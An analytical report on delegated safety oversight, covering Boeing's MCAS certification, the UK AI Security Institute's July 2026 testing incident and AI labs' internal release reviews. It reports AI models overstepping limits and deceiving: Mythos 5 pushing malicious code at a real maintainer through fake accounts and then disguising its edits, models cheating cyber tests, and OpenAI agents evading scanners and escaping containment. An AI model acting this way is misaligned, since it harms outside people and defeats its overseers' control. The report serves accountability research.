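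Boeing had strong reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest, which had ordered 200 aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

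The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

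The committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and concluded that the delegation system created "inherent conflicts of interest". The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in milder language. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure enough independence.

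Government engineers might well have missed the problem if they had done all the work themselves, since Boeing was not telling them what they needed to know. Authorised representatives did notice it. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and the concerns raised in June 2016 were about the failures that caused the crashes. Delegation put people with inside knowledge in a position to find the flaw, but it failed because they had no clear duty to tell the FAA and some reason to fear what would happen if they did.

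### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and the Act prohibits supervisors from interfering with the members' work. These measures address what went wrong with MCAS fairly directly, although the unit's members still work for the manufacturer.

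The Act also required an expert panel to review the system, and the panel reported in February 2024. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The panel found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the unit, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay.

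Taking certification work back from Boeing did not keep a defective aircraft from entering service. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. These certificates are separate from the approval of the design and are the final check on each aircraft before delivery. In January 2024 a panel flew off a nearly new MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA itself had been responsible for that aircraft's certificate, but the missing bolts were behind the cabin wall, where an inspector at the end of the production line was unlikely to find them.

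The FAA has since used this argument to justify returning the work to Boeing. From September 29, 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production (FAA, 2025). On July 20, 2026, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all of them. According to the FAA, eight months of data had shown comparable findings whether the FAA or Boeing did the checks (FAA, 2026).

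This is one of the few direct comparisons between a company's own checks and a regulator's, and the result favours Boeing. The test was not very demanding, though, because Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own and may have been unusually careful while trying to win back its authority. Final checks would also tend to miss hidden defects, whoever did them. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) had criticised the FAA for having no criteria for deciding when to return this authority. The alternating weeks gave the FAA at least some evidence for that decision.

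Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA also raised the monthly limit on MAX production, which it had imposed after the Alaska Airlines accident, from 38 to 47 aircraft. In November 2026 the inspector general announced another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

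### The case for delegation, and whether it applies to AI

The FAA could not easily stop delegating certification work to manufacturers. Its staff is limited, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Manufacturers' engineers also know more about a new aircraft than anyone else, and regulators in other countries delegate work for the same reason.

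Defenders can also point to the safety record. The FAA has relied on delegation for more than fifty years. In 2018 it reported that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in two decades, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. This shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but not that it made flying safer. Better equipment, training and reporting of near misses probably contributed more. The figures also exclude both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

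Some of the conditions that make delegation reasonable in aviation also hold for AI, but most do not.

| Condition in aviation | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The regulator has too few staff, and the company knows its product best | Holds, and probably more strongly |
| Detailed technical requirements exist for engineers to check against | Mostly missing for the most dangerous abilities |
| Much of the delegated work concerns familiar designs | Holds for routine tests, but not for new abilities |
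| The regulator can take work back or withhold approval | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but the US testing centre cannot stop a release |
| Accident rates have fallen for decades | No comparable record |
| An independent body investigates accidents | No equivalent of the NTSB |

The lack of an independent investigator is probably the easiest of these gaps to fill. The European Commission is looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026, but it is also the regulator. The UK AI Security Institute has investigated an incident that arose in one of its own tests. An AI version of the NTSB would need access to companies' records and the right to publish its findings, including those about the regulator, but it would not need power over releases.

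AI companies already test their own models, but their testers generally do not act for a government. Having them act for one would add little safety if they had the same incentives as Boeing's authorised representatives and no duty to report their findings. They would also need to retest any model the company substantially changed after the first tests. In 2021 the inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changes to existing aircraft designs to deal better with new technology, and still lists that recommendation as open.

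## The UK AI Security Institute

AI has no independent accident investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing an AI model, the model attacked a real software project. The institute and Anthropic, the model's developer, then each investigated the incident.

### What the institute does

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the institute in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading AI models before and after release, advise ministers and allied governments on the risks, and research ways to reduce them. They also publish many of their tools. The main one is Inspect, a framework for testing language models, which the institute made freely available in April 2024. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff.

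The institute cannot license a model, certify it as safe or stop its release. It also cannot demand models for testing, so companies supply them voluntarily, often before release. They give the institute more access than paying customers get. For example, they let it switch off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. For one investigation in 2026, it could also read everything the models wrote while reasoning, which companies usually summarise or hide.

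Even without such powers, a biased institute could test a model less thoroughly, describe a danger more mildly, or leave a finding unpublished.

### Possible conflicts of interest

The institute may face pressure from its own department, which wants British businesses and public services to use more AI and has signed agreements with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to help bring that about. A damaging report on a model could embarrass ministers who had recently announced a partnership with its developer. The institute has one advantage over the American testing centre in that its published duties do not include defending the industry abroad.

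The institute describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government" and lists the backing of the prime minister's office among its resources. In that description, it does not claim to be independent of ministers or mention any right to publish findings they dislike.

The institute's leaders have moved between testing AI and advising on AI policy. Jade Leung, the vice-chair, was previously the institute's chief technology officer and has been the prime minister's AI adviser. Henry de Zoete, the director, is also a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Their policy experience makes it more likely that somebody will act on the institute's findings, which the American centre had difficulty achieving in June 2026. However, someone who helped choose the government's AI policy may be slow to publish evidence that it is failing.

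Several of the same people come from AI companies. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and Pawan Mudigonda, one of the research directors, was a scientist at Google DeepMind. Testers may go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join. Civil service rules require officials to declare conflicting interests and can restrict the jobs they take afterwards, but they can do little about an official who only hopes for a job. Much stricter rules would leave the institute with few people able to do the work.

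The institute also helps companies fix the weaknesses it finds, and may later test the fixes. AISI has described continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure, and has tested the monitoring systems that leading companies use internally. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. If a safeguard that the institute helped improve later fails, its testers have to report a failure for which the institute is partly responsible. EU law bars notified bodies from such consultancy.

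The conflict between advising on fixes and retesting them is milder in Britain because the institute does not certify anything. Its testers also need to explain how to fix dangerous flaws to be of much use. Still, the institute's public description of its work does not mention a rule requiring different staff to do the advising and the retesting. An organisation of this size could easily adopt one.

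### Access that a company can withhold

The institute's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, to approved American organisations on September 1, four weeks after the institute published its first report on the July incident. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had let American organisations, but not the institute, vet the model. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out before a release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the government. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

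TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic did not explain why it withheld the model. Despite the timing, American policy is a more likely reason than punishment for the incident report. The US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June, as Kelly (2026) points out in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to partners abroad as quickly as possible. The institute's October report includes results for Mythos 5.1, so it did eventually get the model.

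Whatever the reason, Anthropic broke no rule. A tester that relies on companies for access has an incentive to keep them happy, but the institute's publications show little sign that this has influenced it. OpenAI gave the institute its GPT-6 Astra model to test around the time of its release in early September. On September 28 the institute published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", which reported that the model did this more often than OpenAI's earlier ones. (A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on.) An organisation afraid of losing access would probably have chosen a gentler title, though outsiders cannot know how many findings, if any, the institute decided not to publish.

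### The July 2026 test

The test that went wrong used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

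In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of the people involved had prevented it.

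Several of the institute's own choices made this possible. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. Agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the error does not fully explain what they did.

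Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The institute's general security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | The institute publishes its finding that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capabilities |
| July 25 | The unsanctioned actions begin |
| July 28 | Security staff notice the unusual traffic, and the institute stops all the runs within an hour |
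| By August 4 | The institute tells GitHub, the website where the project is hosted, and works with it to notify the users whom the model had contacted. It also contacts other affected parties |
| August 4 | The institute publishes its incident report |
| October 1 | The institute describes its new security measures |
| October 23 | The institute and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the model's behaviour |

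A week is a short time to investigate and disclose an incident like this. The institute's public summary does not give the date Anthropic and OpenAI learned of it.

The July 21 entry is the most awkward for the institute because it was still running cyber tests with an open internet connection and no live monitoring, even though it had just reported that models broke the rules of such tests. It later admitted that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

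Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and thought the institute was right to disclose the incident. But he agreed that monitoring designed for the test should have been running from the start. His agreement carries considerable weight because he does similar work and might be expected to sympathise with the institute.

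The institute reported these failings candidly, but it was too kind to itself in parts of the report. It described the episode as the kind of thing it exists to uncover, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". In fact, the institute had lost control of the evaluation, and it discovered the behaviour three days late, through an alarm meant for something else.

The report also said that the models tested were not commercially available in the same configuration, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters it builds into Fable 5, the public version. The institute also looked for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests by the time of the iTnews article.

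### What the institute and Anthropic each found

The institute and Anthropic each had an interest in how the incident was explained, since careless testing would reflect badly on the institute and flaws in the model's training would reflect badly on Anthropic. As one would expect, Anthropic's first statements tended to emphasise the testing. In August it told Axios that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

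On October 23, AISI (2026) published "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", a post about the model's part in the incident. Alignment means whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including by respecting limits. During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If the model had just been confused, the institute's set-up would be more to blame.

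Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the incident, as described in the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

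Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet after about four additions, if the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task. In a further experiment, they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers concluded that it had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", producing bad arguments for the target being simulated because they let it finish the task. One such argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

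This is fairly strong evidence against simple confusion, but as the researchers acknowledge, it depends heavily on what the model wrote about its own reasoning, which may not be accurate.

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Three other Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or fewer. However, Anthropic's more recent models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of samples. The institute therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

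According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point, and the rival explanation is improved training. That explanation would suit Anthropic, which did the training. A test that models can recognise is of little use, so the institute's doubts count against its own work and are easier to trust.

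In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. Anthropic repeated that the institute had turned on internet access, but added that this was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time. In its analysis of a separate incident, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, Anthropic admitted that one of its own monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour there, because the model's false reasoning would have seemed to justify it. That affects the model's safety in ordinary use as well as in tests.

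The institute made most of its admissions about its own conduct in the August report. In the October report, it deliberately concentrated on the model and left out some questions that an outside investigator would want to ask, such as who decided to keep the internet connection open after the institute had found models cheating, and whether anyone objected.

### Whether anyone independent has reviewed it

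The institute and Anthropic each described the other's analysis as independent. They wrote their reports separately but worked closely together and discussed their findings. A few researchers on each side could read the complete records of the runs. The institute also depended on Anthropic's technology for the investigation. It ran the simulations with its own version of Petri, a testing tool Anthropic developed, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to conduct the 100 scenarios for comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's.

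The cooperation was still useful. Anthropic and the institute both had the evidence, so either could have contradicted the other in public, and hiding anything important would have been risky. But they had little reason to challenge each other where their interests coincided. Both want this kind of testing to continue, and neither would gain by asking whether Anthropic should have checked how the institute would monitor the model before handing it over with its filters off.

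The institute said in August that it planned to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review. In October it was sharing the records with METR, but the review was still to come. METR has no legal power to obtain documents, so it will depend on what the institute and Anthropic choose to hand over.

A review of the July incident would also be much more convincing if neither the institute nor Anthropic had a veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a different Anthropic document for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

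### Voluntary access or legal powers

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point out that developers publish some of the institute's findings in their own system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic, for example, included one of the institute's findings about Mythos 5 in its card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, draws on that finding in a passage about models becoming less safe. Anthropic's publication of it is good evidence that companies do not suppress every unwelcome finding, although a company still decides what goes into its card.

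The institute also publishes its own findings. In February 2026 it described an automated method for getting around the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. In July, after US officials had told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments, the two bodies still released a joint study of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The study found that the model was behind the leading American ones in cyber capabilities, a result US officials were unlikely to object to.

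The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, is among those who argue that the AI Security Institute needs statutory powers because voluntary testing works only while companies find it convenient. The release of Mythos 5.1 is a good example. A statute could require developers to provide a model before releasing it in Britain, and could protect the institute's right to publish its findings. It could go further and let the institute delay or block a release.

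However, a British law might not have made a difference to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it cannot easily force an American company to hand over a model the company does not sell there. That would be even harder if US export controls forbade the company to share the model.

Requiring companies to cooperate might also make them less forthcoming. The institute can now test models with their filters off and sometimes read their full reasoning, but under a legal requirement a company might offer only what the law specified. The FAA had far more power over Boeing than the institute has over any company, and Boeing still did not tell it about the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS. But voluntary cooperation is not a reliable substitute for legal power, since a company is most likely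 to withdraw it when it has something to hide.

The power to block a release would create a conflict that the institute does not have now, because it would help a company design its safeguards and then decide whether they were good enough. It would need to keep its advisers out of those decisions, and ministers courting AI companies would have a stronger reason to pressure it. A right of access and a right to publish would avoid most of these problems and address the institute's main weakness, its reliance on the companies' goodwill.

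The July incident also suggests a gap in oversight that extra powers for the institute would not fill. Its staff were running dangerous software on the open internet, and no outside safety inspector oversaw them. A law that let the institute examine AI companies could reasonably make another body responsible for examining the institute.

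## AI companies that test and approve their own models

The UK AI Security Institute can warn that a model is dangerous, but the company that built the model normally decides whether to release it. The company relies mostly on tests that its own staff designed and ran. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether to release models that could pose catastrophic risks, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The first frameworks were voluntary. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow one, but lets them decide most of its contents.

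### How each company decides

The three frameworks work in broadly the same way. The company sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. Staff test whether a new model has reached a threshold. If it has, they must show that the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The most thorough way to do this is with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument of the kind common in aviation and nuclear power. Someone more senior then accepts or rejects the argument.

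At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. The *Preparedness Framework* describes this group as made up of leaders from across the company. Senior management can reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

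OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or call off the release. The advisory group may check these decisions but apparently doesn't have to check all of them. The move to employee use matters because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

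Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Most releases fall between risk reports, so Anthropic publishes a shorter analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

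Google is the least specific about who approves its models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires "the appropriate governance function" to approve a model that has reached a threshold, but does not name that function. Elsewhere, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, calls the framework's governance section "thin", which is fair, since the section is a single paragraph.

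| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and run the tests | Company staff, plus outside testers for the most capable models | Company staff, plus outsiders where appropriate | Company staff, plus outside experts as needed |
| Write the safety argument | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, in a risk report | Staff, in a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities |
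| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Decide | Senior management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Overrule | Board and its safety committee | Board, most of whose members the trust elects | Not made public |

### Whether the builders may take part

Section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act is a useful test for AI companies, although it does not bind them. Applied by analogy, it would let the people who built a model answer questions about it openly, but not help decide on its release or privately advise whoever did. None of the three frameworks has such a rule, and none excludes people who would gain from a launch through their shares or bonuses. Excluding them would be difficult in companies that pay many of their staff partly in shares.

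People who lead model development have also held some of the main safety posts. When OpenAI set up its first board safety committee in May 2024, the members included its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Carrier Management, 2024). In the same year, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer, according to AI Productivity. Both men helped lead the research that the safety rules were supposed to check. Like the former prosecutor in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, a chief scientist who has spent a year on a model may want to validate that work. But a chief scientist also has the standing to stop a launch, which a junior safety specialist lacks.

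Anthropic's policy is much stricter about outside reviewers. An organisation that reviews one of the company's risk reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individual reviewers or the managers above them. None of these people may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The policy sets no such limits for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision.

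At OpenAI and Anthropic, and presumably at Google DeepMind, the builders and the testers ultimately answer to the same chief executive. Prosecutors and judges at US agencies also share a boss, but section 554(d) keeps them apart. Anthropic has partial substitutes for such a rule. It shows the full risk report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations anonymously to an executive who does not work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member also receives it.

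### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on the original committee, but OpenAI announced in September 2024 that he had left and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would be chair, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general set for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

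In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He knows more about testing models than most directors would, because he worked at the US government's testing centre. He also attends the company's board meetings but has no vote there.

This committee is the closest thing to external separation at any of the three companies. It still depends on information from managers and from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI had not named as of April 2025. Outsiders also cannot see how the committee uses its powers. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training, it mentioned neither the committee nor the advisory group, which may mean that neither had much to do with the decision.

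Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the company's board, which gives it more power over who runs the company than over what the company releases. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Fortune, October 2026), an article on the company's filing to go public, reports that the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. In that respect they resemble the mayor in *Dugan v. Ohio*, whose salary did not depend on his verdicts.

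However, the trust normally learns about a release decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The trust and the board must approve a risk report in advance only if the case for release depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a dangerous model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The directors whom the trust elects could presumably dismiss a chief executive who released a dangerous model, but only after the release.

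According to Fortune, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. This has the advantage of giving public shareholders very little power to demand faster launches. But it leaves most other questions to the founders, who have the most invested in the company's models. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken the financial motive, but they can keep their voting control afterward. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

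Google has nothing similar. Its AGI Futures Council, which considers more advanced AI, consists of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Safety teams and testing time

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month, and Leike complained publicly that safety had become less of a priority than products. The team did research and did not approve releases, so closing it is only indirect evidence about how well OpenAI tested its models. Still, management could close the team without anyone else's permission, and a team in that position will find it hard to resist management.

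In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the framework OpenAI published shortly afterwards, which combined automated tests with more detailed reviews. Automation can save time, but a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

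It is unclear who tests OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team responsible. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the best evidence available about how a company's internal checks work, partly because OpenAI disclosed so much of it.

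In July, OpenAI described a model that could work on its own for long periods. While employees were using it, the model took a series of steps to get around a security scanner and stated this purpose in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI stopped using the model internally and rebuilt its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions. Its staff caught the problem before the public had the model, but after the model had gained access to the company's systems.

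The escape that led to the hacking of Hugging Face the same month was a much more serious failure. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, mainly a research model that it did not plan to release. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, and used them to pass messages to other agents they were supposed to be isolated from. They also reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, which may have alerted the staff, rather than an alarm, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

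OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which models used tools. It had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work, such as the main training runs. This was a reasonable way to save money, but it relied on OpenAI's own judgement about where the danger was.

In the same August 18 announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety work. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

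OpenAI had also concluded on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company determined to launch would have been tempted to rate its model lower, so the rating is good evidence that the testers had some influence. The rating led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released Astra in early September, about a month after first suspecting that it was this dangerous.

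On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A month earlier it had announced that staff should pause any suspicious activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the "kill switch" had failed.

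OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher running the job has not included a way to stop it. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It is therefore asking its reviewers to judge less rigorous arguments than those made for an aircraft or a reactor.

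OpenAI also publishes cases of misbehaviour by its agents. By October 16 it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In one, a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics website and took data. Any employee can propose a case for publication, but if people disagree about whether to publish it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The case may involve the failure of a model or safeguard that the group endorsed.

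Internal safety review depends on employees who feel able to raise concerns. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the board committee and the advisory group that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts. They were hardly neutral, and they acknowledged that other accounts of events were circulating. But Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. If people in those jobs could not tell which contacts with outsiders were allowed, their colleagues probably could not either.

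### Companies that amend their own rules

A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. When US agencies change their rules, they normally have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain the result. Anthropic only has to publish a change by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California and EU law, gives the company up to 30 days after a material change to publish it. OpenAI's board committee sees such changes "for oversight", but the framework does not require the committee to approve them.

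Several changes have relaxed a rule or made a threshold harder to reach:

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows up to six months between full assessments, instead of three | Testing so often left too little time for thorough work |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm |
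| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its "ASL-3" security measures to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the relevant risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gives up its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Pausing alone could leave less careful companies in front |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated AI research | Steady progress does not mean that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development |

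The timing of some of these changes looks bad. Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive", since the company's previous framework had treated as a critical danger a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests.

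The February 2026 change was the most important. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises only the former unconditionally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

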